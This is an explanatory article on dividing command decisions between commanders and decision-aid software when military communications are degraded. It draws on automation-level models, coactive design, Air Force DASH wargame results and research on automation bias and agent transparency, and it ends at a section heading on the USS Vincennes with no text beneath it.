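# Human-machine teaming in command decisions and how algorithms should act when communications are degraded

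## Human-machine command teams and degraded communications

In a human-machine command team, a commander shares the work of deciding with software called a decision aid. The software may interpret incoming reports, propose actions, rank them or, with permission, carry one out. It usually depends on communications to receive reports, send proposals to the commander and receive the commander's answers. These links often fail in war, so the team's designers have to decide beforehand what the software does when that happens.

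Military writers divide the commander's job into command and control. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the US Army's research laboratory, defines command as the authoritative act of making decisions and ordering action, and control as monitoring and influencing that action through direction, feedback, information and communications. Control depends on a radio more than command does. A commander whose radio fails still has authority over a unit and responsibility for it, but can no longer follow or change what the unit does.

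Degraded communications are links that are delayed, low in capacity, intermittent, one-way, falsified or absent. US military texts use the abbreviation DDIL, for denied, degraded, intermittent and limited. Links can be degraded by hills, distance, broken equipment or jamming, in which an enemy drowns a radio signal in noise. Units also go silent by choice, since a transmission can give away their position. McDowell and colleagues expect the problem to grow because more lethal weapons push command posts to disperse, and dispersed staffs have to transmit what they once said in person.

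A partly working communications link can be harder to handle than a complete outage. If the link is slow, a commander may approve a proposal that is already out of date. If it is one-way, the commander may read the proposal but be unable to answer it. If messages are being falsified, the answer may come from the enemy.

### Three ambulances and two collection points

As a hypothetical example, a forward medical post a few kilometres behind the fighting has three ambulances parked outside. Wounded soldiers gather at two collection points, one to the north and one to the south. A decision aid on a computer at the post receives casualty reports from both points and the position of each ambulance, then works out where each one should go. The officer who commands the ambulances is away from the post and reachable only by radio. The medics at the post are busy with patients and have no authority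 to send vehicles out.

Suppose the northern point reports four wounded and the southern point one. The aid proposes sending two of the three ambulances north and one south. If the ambulances are interchangeable and any of them may stay behind, only ten assignments are possible, so a person could check the proposal on paper. The decision is still hard because sending all three leaves none for the next call, and the aid's information about each point is only as recent as the last report from it. The commander, who may have information the aid lacks, such as a blocked road, hears the proposal over the radio and approves it, rejects it or orders something else.

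### In the loop and on the loop

The commander in this arrangement is "in the loop" because no ambulance moves until a person approves. If the ambulances left on the aid's instruction and the commander could only call them back, the commander would be "on the loop". The Pentagon made a similar distinction in revised targeting doctrine, which it approved in April 2026 but did not publish. Bloomberg News reported, in a story NDTV carried that June, that the doctrine describes a human initiating actions in current practice and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors.

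A commander in the loop must approve each dispatch, while a commander on the loop can stop ambulances that the software would otherwise send. With a working radio, both arrangements may well send the same ambulances to the same places. If the radio fails, ambulances that need the commander's approval stay parked and the wounded wait. With the commander on the loop, the ambulances still go and the commander can no longer stop them, although the software runs as before. The system is then unsupervised until the link returns, even if its documentation describes it as supervised.

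### When a decision aid approaches a weapon

An autonomous weapon identifies a target, selects it and applies force to it by itself. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) list these as the critical functions. A decision aid only proposes an action. The distinction is not fully settled, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

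The difference between a decision aid and an autonomous weapon is partly a matter of permissions. The Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that the software company Palantir supplies to the US military, includes a component that proposes which weapons platform and munition to use against each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Like ambulance dispatch, this is a problem of matching vehicles to places. Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). But if a commander allowed such an aid to transmit its assignments as orders, and the weapons platform fired on receiving them, the aid and the platform together would identify,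 select and strike targets without any new algorithm.

A military could come to let a decision aid act without approval in small steps. It might first let the aid act alone in routine cases, then treat a commander's silence as consent after a set number of seconds, then drop the need for approval whenever the link is down. Engineers grade such steps as levels of automation. Degraded communications are the best practical reason for the last step, because an aid that needs approval is useless when it cannot reach anyone who can give it.

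A decision aid with permission to dispatch ambulances affects who waits for help. It differs from a weapon in the consequences of a mistake and in whether anyone can undo it. A driver sent to the wrong place can turn round if the message gets through.

Requiring a person's approval does not ensure adequate human control either. Madison and colleagues draw on a principle from the debate over autonomous weapons, that pressing a button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, falls short of acceptable human control. They apply the same concern to decision aids, which can reduce commanders to supervising outputs they have no real way to question. Speed makes this more likely. Tom's Hardware reports a claim by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping, that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. It also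 reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people with Maven to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If all 20 only reviewed recommendations at that maximum rate, each recommendation would get 72 seconds. Nobody has claimed that the corps works this way, but the calculation illustrates how little scrutiny an approval can involve.

### Where a link can break

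The team depends on links between the aid and its commander, between the commander and higher headquarters, and between the aid and any remote data or models it uses. What the team loses depends on which link fails.

When the radio between the medical post and the commander fails, the aid still has its casualty reports and can still work out an assignment, but the person entitled to approve it can't be reached. The aid also loses the commander's corrections, which carried information that no sensor had supplied. The commander remains answerable for ambulances whose movements he or she can now only guess. Independent action then becomes a pressing question, because wounded people may be waiting at both points while a sound proposal goes unapproved.

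When the commander loses contact with higher headquarters, the commander can still talk to the post and direct the ambulances. But the local team no longer receives what headquarters learns or decides, such as new orders, a change of purpose, the movements of neighbouring units, or another unit's more urgent claim on the same vehicles. If brigade headquarters has closed the northern road so that artillery can move up, the commander's plan and the aid's recommendation may both be to send two ambulances north, and both would be wrong because news of the closure has not reached the team.

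McDowell and colleagues trace one way of coordinating when communications fail to Helmuth von Moltke, the 19th-century Prussian field marshal, who selected and trained officers to think so alike that they could predict one another's actions without exchanging messages. His methods relied on commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose that guides subordinates when no further orders arrive. The modern practice of mission command also rests on commander's intent. McDowell and colleagues propose a software counterpart in which every level of the hierarchy would run its own local copy of a planning aid. Each copy would predict the likely actions of friendly and enemy forces, so that units could stay coordinated with fewer messages.

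They illustrate the idea with an invented scene that shows its weak point well. Jamming begins earlier than a major expected, and the aid offers three new plans. It estimates that every unit in the operation will probably have the cautious plan near the top of its list. A battalion far to the west, however, is unlikely to have the bolder and better plan among its options, because the jamming, the terrain and the reach of its own sensors leave it with a different picture. The bolder plan becomes workable only after another officer acts to get a small emergency message through to that battalion. Copies of the same software reach different answers from different data, and the better plan in this scene still depends on some working communication.

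A companion paper, *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), says that estimating what teammates will do when communications are degraded is hard with or without AI. It adds that existing methods for planning among several agents handle only simple restrictions, such as a time delay or a range that depends on distance alone. Both papers are proposals for research. They aim to prevent harm like that in the battle of Nasiriyah in 2003. Madison, McDowell and colleagues recount that communications broke down there between Marine units, ground forces and air support, and an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on Marines by mistake.

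The remaining link connects the aid to its inputs. If casualty reports stop arriving from the northern point, the aid can keep calculating from the last one, and its proposal will look the same on the screen as it did when that report was new. The commander may still approve it without realising that the wounded have moved or doubled in number. The loss of a remotely hosted model is easier to notice. If the post's computer sent spoken reports to a data centre for conversion into figures, a cut would leave the aid with recordings it could not use, and the medics or the commander would have to enter the figures by hand.

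An enemy can cause that loss without interfering with radio communications. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, did not report that the strikes had interrupted any military system, but he used them to argue for government-controlled computing power. His plan includes self-contained units of up to one megawatt that would analyse drone footage and other sensor data in theatre, even when completely disconnected.

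A supplier can also withdraw a model, or a government can forbid its use. The Reuters story in Newsmax noted that Maven used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk in a dispute over safety guardrails. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 addresses part of this problem by calling for contracts that prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). Such contracts would not help a medical post that has lost its connection to the server.

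The computer's location determines which of these links is most exposed. An aid on a laptop beside the commander needs no radio to reach them, but every casualty report has to travel further to the aid. An aid at the medical post is close to the ambulances but far from the commander. The choice of location may not help much against a powerful jammer near the post, which could cut several links at once.

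### Use in late 2026

Decision aids of this kind are widely used in the US military. Project Maven began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, and its successor now combines drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply data for commanders. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Counts vary by source, and Tom's Hardware put active users at just over 20,000 in the spring. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the units its order covers (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

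The growth followed Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began early in 2026. Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. In his written statement to Congress, he describes targeting timelines shrinking "from days into seconds" in one passage and from weeks to hours in another, perhaps because the passages refer to different steps. These claims about volume and speed come from officials responsible for the programme. They do not show how often the recommendations were wrong, how often commanders rejected them, or how the system performed for units that had lost their connection.

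The uses are also spreading beyond targeting. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among them. Stanley's statement mentions data sharing with TRAC2ES, the military's system for managing patient movement. An aid that assigns ambulances would modestly extend work already under way.

In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That assurance covers only this system, but the April targeting doctrine, as quoted by Bloomberg, says that the speed of future warfare "may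 require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

Equipment for units that lose their connection is at an earlier stage. Stanley told Congress in May that his office was installing Maven-linked computers with forward units in the Middle East and speeding up delivery of four more data nodes. In September, Mazol still described containerised computing at the front as something the department needed, and the funding request was before Congress.

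The Pentagon is also reorganising around uncrewed vehicles, which often have to operate where links are poor. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to expand autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). It is separate from a smaller command with a similar name, which US Southern Command had begun setting up in April, according to DefenseScoop. At the start of December Hegseth's command was still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials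 in charge of the project wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate authorities he already has.

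## Dividing decisions between commander and algorithm

Before an ambulance leaves the medical post, somebody has to collect the casualty reports, work out what they mean, choose a vehicle and order it to move. The commander can hand any of these steps to software and keep the rest. Engineers have studied how to divide work this way since the 1970s, mainly in aviation, industrial control rooms and robotics. Most of them grade how much of a task the machine performs, while a rival approach starts from how the people and the machine depend on each other.

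### Levels and stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of automation in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. An underwater vehicle without a cable communicates mostly by sound, which is slow and carries little data, so its operator can't steer every movement.

Their scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a shortlist and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. At level 7 it always reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if the person asks, and at level 9 it reports only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it decides and acts without involving anyone.

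The ambulance dispatch aid is at level 4 if a medic passes on the commander's order, and at level 5 if the software sends the order itself once the commander approves. If the radio fails, a level 6 aid in practice operates at level 10, because the commander can neither veto a dispatch nor learn of it.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine is doing. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each stage its own level. Drawing on this work, *What to Automate* (2013) uses "type" for the part of human information processing that a machine supports and "level" for the division of control. A household smoke alarm automates gathering and analysis completely and leaves the choice to whoever hears it. Connecting the alarm to sprinklers automates the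 choice and the action as well.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens meant their scheme as a design procedure. The designer picks a provisional level of automation for each stage and asks how it would affect people's workload, skills and awareness of the situation. The designer then adjusts the levels to account for the machine's reliability and the harm a wrong action would do. Parasuraman and his colleagues accepted high automation of gathering and analysing information if the machine was reliable, but were more cautious about automating decisions when the risk was high. By this reasoning, the ambulance aid could merge casualty reports by itself, but should probably only propose where to send the vehicles.

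Leaving the decision to a person is a weaker safeguard than it appears if that person has no source of information besides the machine. *Exploring the Potential of a Machine Teammate* (Barton and Chuprevich, 2022) recounts a false alarm in October 1960, when early warning systems in Greenland reported incoming Soviet missiles with a claimed accuracy of 99.9%. The operators worked out that the system was tracking the rising moon. The machine had gathered and analyzed the data, and the decision to retaliate remained with people, but human control helped only because they could put the warning in context. A commander who knows the two collection points only through the aid's summary has much less context.

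### What people lose as automation increases

The main evidence for the stage scheme comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, in which Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments. They ordered the conditions by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over a later stage or works at a higher level within a stage. They then examined routine performance, workload, performance when the automation failed, and situation awareness, or how well people knew what was going on.

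In the experiments summarised by Onnasch and colleagues, routine performance improved as the degree of automation rose, and workload fell, though less consistently. People also knew less about the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The experiments were summarised by statistical significance, so the results show the direction of each effect more clearly than its size. Johnson (2025), writing about industrial work, describes the danger as an operator who is "out of the loop".

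An experiment on pilots shows the same boundary in a military task. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation, and partial automation, in which the computer found the target and the pilot kept control of weapon release. Tracking errors were higher under manual control than under either form of automation. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the researchers took this as support for leaving weapon release to the pilot. However, this is indirect evidence about whether the pilot would release the weapon at the right time.

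Researchers disagree about how far these findings apply to real workplaces. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off and argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can resolve doubts about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. A headquarters under attack is surely a complex system. The 18 experiments therefore justify checking for these losses in a command team, but they are a poor basis for estimating them.

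The experiments also cover only the case in which the automation fails and a person has to take over, much as the medics would have to enter figures by hand if their software lost contact with its data centre. They do not cover the case in which the radio link to the commander fails and the software keeps working without the commander.

### Coactive design

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues proposed the rival method, coactive design, in 2014. They objected to assigning whole tasks to either a person or a machine, because in most joint work each party relies on the other throughout. A designer using their method first breaks the job into small tasks and lists the abilities each one requires. For every task, the designer records whether each party could do it alone and reliably, alone but with mistakes, only with help, or not at all, and whether another party's help is essential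 or would only make the work faster or more reliable.

The interface then has to supply whatever those dependencies require. Johnson and colleagues group the requirements under observability, predictability and directability. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them, and directability means each can influence what the other does.

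Suppose the commander learns that the northern road is closed. A level 4 aid is only required to suggest one assignment. The commander can reject it, but the aid may then propose sending a different pair of ambulances down the same closed road. A coactive analysis would record that the aid can match vehicles to casualties on its own but makes mistakes about roads, which the commander can correct. The designer would then have the aid display the route it assumes and let the commander enter the closure.

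The analysis is especially useful for degraded communications because every dependency between the post and the commander relies on a message that might not arrive. When the radio fails, tasks that require the commander's help stop, while tasks for which that help is optional continue with more mistakes. Observability and directability are lost with the link. Predictability can remain because it depends on what each party learned about the other beforehand, much as Moltke's officers could anticipate one another without messages.

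Johnson's team used coactive design for its winning entry in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a restricted link. One win isn't enough to tell how much of the success was due to the method and how much to the team's skill. The method is also laborious because the table grows with every task and team member, and its entries depend on the designer's judgement of what each party can do.

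Levels and stages are much quicker to use than coactive analysis. They give engineers, commanders and lawyers a shared vocabulary, and they let researchers place different systems on one scale, which Onnasch and colleagues needed to combine their experiments. They are little help in describing useful jobs that fall outside the sequence from information to action. For example, Barton and Chuprevich model the 1994 incident in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq, and consider using AI to authenticate and to integrate the team's communications. Neither job has an obvious place on a ten-level scale, and both need communications links. A designer could reasonably use the four stages for a first draft and save coactive analysis for tasks that cross a link.

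### Whether the team beats its better member

Both methods assume that a person and a machine can do better together than either can alone, which is often false. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared human-AI combinations with whichever of the two did better alone. The preregistered meta-analysis covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

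On average, the combination of human and algorithm did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations. A trial that compares commanders with and without an aid may therefore show a large improvement even if the aid would have done better alone.

Teams of people and AI tended to lose performance on decisions and did better at creating content, according to MIT Sloan (2024), where the research took place. Teaming improved performance when people were better than the AI alone and reduced it when the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while less skilled people reject its good answers or, through automation bias, accept its bad ones.

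This result suggests that a commander who changes assignments could make them worse on average if the aid is better at matching ambulances to casualties. But commanders may know things that the aid doesn't, such as the road closure, and they approve assignments partly because they are answerable for them. Researchers gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance in only a handful of the experiments, so the average result is weak evidence about a division in which the commander decides which roads are usable and the aid does the matching.

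The experiments also predate current AI models. Better models make it more likely that the AI alone is stronger than the human alone, which is when combinations lost. Realism remains a problem in more recent reviews. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a broad survey of the field, cites an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, which found mostly laboratory work of limited real-world applicability.

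### The Air Force's DASH and MASH experiments

Since 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of wargames closer to command work, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The participants are mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from control stations. Software companies write tools for them over about two weeks, often sitting beside them. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force has a model that divides command and control into 52 decisions. Each DASH takes up one function from that model.

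DASH 1, in April 2025, concerned which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards an "actionable entity", which Breaking Defense says might be a hostile or friendly unit, a relationship or an event. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, describes American and Canadian battle managers working through a scenario with their existing tools and then similar ones with the new software. Average decision time fell seven-fold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Since the unaided run came first, practice may account for some of the improvement.

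In July 2025, the tools in DASH 2 had to match weapons to targets. They made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Accuracy was again on par with people's. In one case, about 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single correction would have raised that above 90%. At 70% validity, 300 options for a problem would include 90 invalid ones. The tools ranked their recommendations, which helps if the invalid ones end up near the bottom.

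The software's mistakes were not easy to see. Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the programme, said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but that some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). He gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). A person has to know the weapon and check the weather to notice that mistake.

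The speed figures for DASH 2 are hard to reconcile. By Claude's numbers, the software delivered a set of plans 120 times faster, while Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that it made recommendations 16 times faster. A participating airman said the unaided process took about ten minutes. These figures may refer to different parts of the job, but the Air Force hasn't published when timing started and stopped.

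DASH 3, in September 2025, produced the most quoted result. The tools had to write full courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software took under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

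The comparison favoured the software in several ways, which Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare, although most participants had trained for air operations. They put the crews under time pressure and gave both sides about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people partly forgot. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so its software could read them. The 97% is the score of the best tool out of several, and the Air Force didn't publish the others' scores. Organisers added weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include it, so mistakes like the one about cloud may have had less chance to appear.

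The published results from DASH 3 did not include a score for people and software working together. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The people who finished those plans may have improved them or introduced new faults. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that this is worth checking, because the best software in DASH 3 appeared to be much better than the people.

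The Air Force combined three functions in May 2026 in the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the means of doing it and a third added the supporting forces. The tools came from separate companies and exchanged data through government software. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could complete five or six with the tool. This is one officer's recollection, and the release gives no error rates. Ohlund said afterwards that data analysis was continuing, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

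Error rates matter more when tools work in sequence. If each of the three tools were right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent and uncorrected, the sequence would be right about 73% of the time. Another DASH in July 2026 again compared crews with and without the companies' tools, this time with rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed, options or errors.

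None of the five releases mentions slowing, jamming or cutting the links between the crews, the software and its data. A Space Force officer at MASH mentioned contested electromagnetic environments, but she was describing her service's work. The releases also omit how many crews there were, how much they varied and how serious the errors were. The speeds are therefore best read as results for a team in one place with working connections and prepared data. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* makes a similar criticism of DASH 3 and warns that officers who always plan with software may lose the ability to plan without it, which they would need in an outage.

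### Dividing the ambulance decisions

The Air Force's practice of treating each small decision separately also works for the medical post. The table lists the decisions involved in sending an ambulance, for a case in which only the radio between the post and the commander has failed.

| Decision | Stage | Who takes it with the radio working | What they need from others | Who could take it with the radio dead |
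|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many wounded are at each point? | Gathering | The aid | Reports from both points | The aid, while reports keep arriving |
| Is a report too old or doubtful to use? | Analysis | The commander, after the aid shows its age | Local knowledge of the collection point | A medic with time to look |
| Which roads are open? | Analysis | The commander | News from headquarters and drivers | A driver, for the road ahead only |
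| Does another unit need the ambulances more? | Choosing | Headquarters, through the commander | Requests from other units | Nobody at the post |
| How many ambulances should stay behind? | Choosing | The commander | An estimate of the next calls | Nobody, unless the commander has set a number |
| Which ambulance goes where? | Choosing | The commander, on the aid's proposal | The reserve, the open roads and the casualty count | The aid or a medic, with prior permission |
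| When does it leave? | Acting | The commander | A proposal to approve | The aid or a medic, with prior permission |
| Should it turn back on the way? | Acting | The driver or the commander | News of changes on the route | The driver |

When the radio fails, the aid can still match vehicles to casualties, and a medic can still read the result and tell a driver to go. They lack only the commander's permission to assign vehicles and order them to leave, which the commander can grant in advance. The commander could give this authority to the medic rather than the software. Having the medic approve the aid's proposals would keep a person in the loop at the post, but it would take some of the medic's attention away from patients.

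Asking the medic for permission would not help with road closures or another unit's claim on the ambulances, because the post has lost access to that information. The medic has no more information than the decision aid, and could approve a journey north without knowing that brigade headquarters has closed the road. The driver may be the first to find out, which is a reason to let the driver decide whether to turn back even when the radio works.

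The reserve is the easiest choice to settle beforehand because the commander only has to give a number. Keeping one of the three ambulances at the post reduces the ten possible assignments to six. It also rules out the aid's original proposal of two vehicles north and one south, so the aid or the medic would have to decide which point gets fewer. If the southern point then reported ten wounded, the commander might want to release the last ambulance, but no one at the post could ask.

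## Presenting recommendations a commander can judge

The commander of the three ambulances hears the aid's proposals over the radio. The commander could obey a message consisting only of "two north, one south" but would have almost no basis for judging it. To judge it, the commander also needs the aid's reasons, the result it forecasts, its confidence, the age of its data and the options it left out.

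The details given with a decision aid's recommendation help when the commander can compare them with something he or she already knows. If the aid recommends sending two ambulances north because four wounded were reported there, a commander who has heard that a passing truck picked up three of them will see the mistake. A forecast arrival time of 12 minutes may reveal that the aid's route uses a closed road. A confidence figure helps the commander decide how hard to look for such mistakes, if it matches how often the aid is right. The age of a casualty report matters most when the link to the collection point is failing.

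Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that options selected by a machine can narrow a decision before any human review begins. Their essay is opinion and has no data, but the ambulance example shows how this could happen. If the aid presents only the three assignments it ranks highest out of ten, and all three empty the post, a commander who picks from the list can't keep an ambulance in reserve.

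### The agent transparency model

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which describes what a person needs to know about a software agent, a program that makes plans to reach an objective. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes the model's three levels: the agent's actions and plans (level 1), its reasoning (level 2), and the outcomes it predicts (level 3).

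For the ambulances, level 1 would show the proposed assignment. Level 2 would add that the northern point reported more wounded, and level 3 would add when each vehicle should arrive and how many people it should bring back. The three levels don't specifically include the age of the data or the rejected options, so a designer has to add those separately.

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with a simplified simulation of defending a coastal base. Participants supervised uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles through 24 scenarios. They saw only level 1 information in eight scenarios, levels 1 and 2 in another eight, and all three levels in the rest. In each scenario the agent offered two plans and recommended one. Alerts during the scenario supported the recommended plan 63% of the time and the other plan 37%. A participant who always accepted the recommendation would have been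 right in 63% of scenarios. To do better, participants had to notice when the other plan was the right choice.

Participants accepted fewer bad plans and rejected fewer good ones when the display included the agent's reasoning, with or without its predictions. Their trust ratings rose when they saw all three levels. The extra information did not increase workload or slow their responses, although earlier research had found these effects. Barnes and colleagues, who work at the laboratory that developed the model, report the direction of these effects but not their size or the number of participants.

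A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues separated the agent's uncertainty from its predictions. Showing uncertainty improved performance, most clearly by helping people reject the agent's plan when the alternative was correct, but trust ratings did not rise significantly this time. Showing uncertainty had no clear benefit in experiments with a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad. Barnes and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to learn where it helps and how best to display it.

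In another series of simulations at the laboratory, an agent suggested new routes for a convoy while the operator also watched for threats. Short written explanations made operators less likely to accept bad suggestions, but superfluous information hurt their performance. Operators may not need to follow the calculation behind a recommendation. Users of the full base-defence system couldn't see how its planner worked, so they compared its options by fuel consumption, time to target and similar measures.

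Short explanations also suit a poor radio link. The ambulance aid could transmit: "Two north, one south. North reported four wounded 40 minutes ago. South reported one, five minutes ago. Assumes north road open. Leaves none at post. Alternative: one each way, one held back." This takes about 15 seconds to read aloud. If the link could carry only half of it, the age of the northern report and the assumption about the road would be worth keeping, because the commander might have better information about both.

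### Automation bias and unwarranted rejection

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that should have led the person to reject it. It can also make people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both effects in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. When the automated aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

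People also reject good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. A commander who once caught the ambulance aid using a closed road might likewise overrule it where it is usually right. The wounded would then wait longer because of a mistake the designers may already have fixed.

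*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) examined both automation bias, which is relying too much on automated advice, and the opposite tendency to reject it. In this preregistered experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and could reconsider after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and descriptions of the aid's competence also affected how people used the advice.

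This suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make some officers more prone to automation bias than no training would. But the participants were members of the public, with no lives at stake and no staff to consult. The researchers also compared people with different levels of knowledge rather than training them.

Evidence from military participants is thinner. Barnes and colleagues describe a 2014 simulation in which nine people with Israeli combat experience played ground commanders and exchanged annotated images with a drone operator. They found both snapshots and images tied to fixed landmarks useful, but the simulation tested a display format, not whether participants could spot bad advice. The Air Force's DASH trials used serving battle managers, but the published results do not show how often they caught an invalid plan.

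### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can make people trust a recommendation without helping them judge it, which is a serious objection to transparency. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was correct.

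Mark Steyvers and colleagues found a similar problem with language models, programs trained on text to produce written answers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but did not make the answers more accurate.

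The transparency experiments partly answer the objection because they measured correct rejections as well as trust. In Stowers and colleagues' study, performance improved without a significant rise in trust. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' simulation also received alerts that they could compare with the agent's reasoning, whereas Bansal and colleagues' participants had only the text that the AI had read. An explanation is probably more useful to someone who has separate evidence to check it against, as the ambulance commander does when a driver has reported on the road's condition.

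Designers can also ask people to think before seeing the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including making people decide for themselves first. The methods reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Because these methods also take time, the ambulance commander could state only which roads are open and how many vehicles to hold back before hearing the proposal, which would be easier than working out the whole assignment.

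### USS Vincennes, 1988

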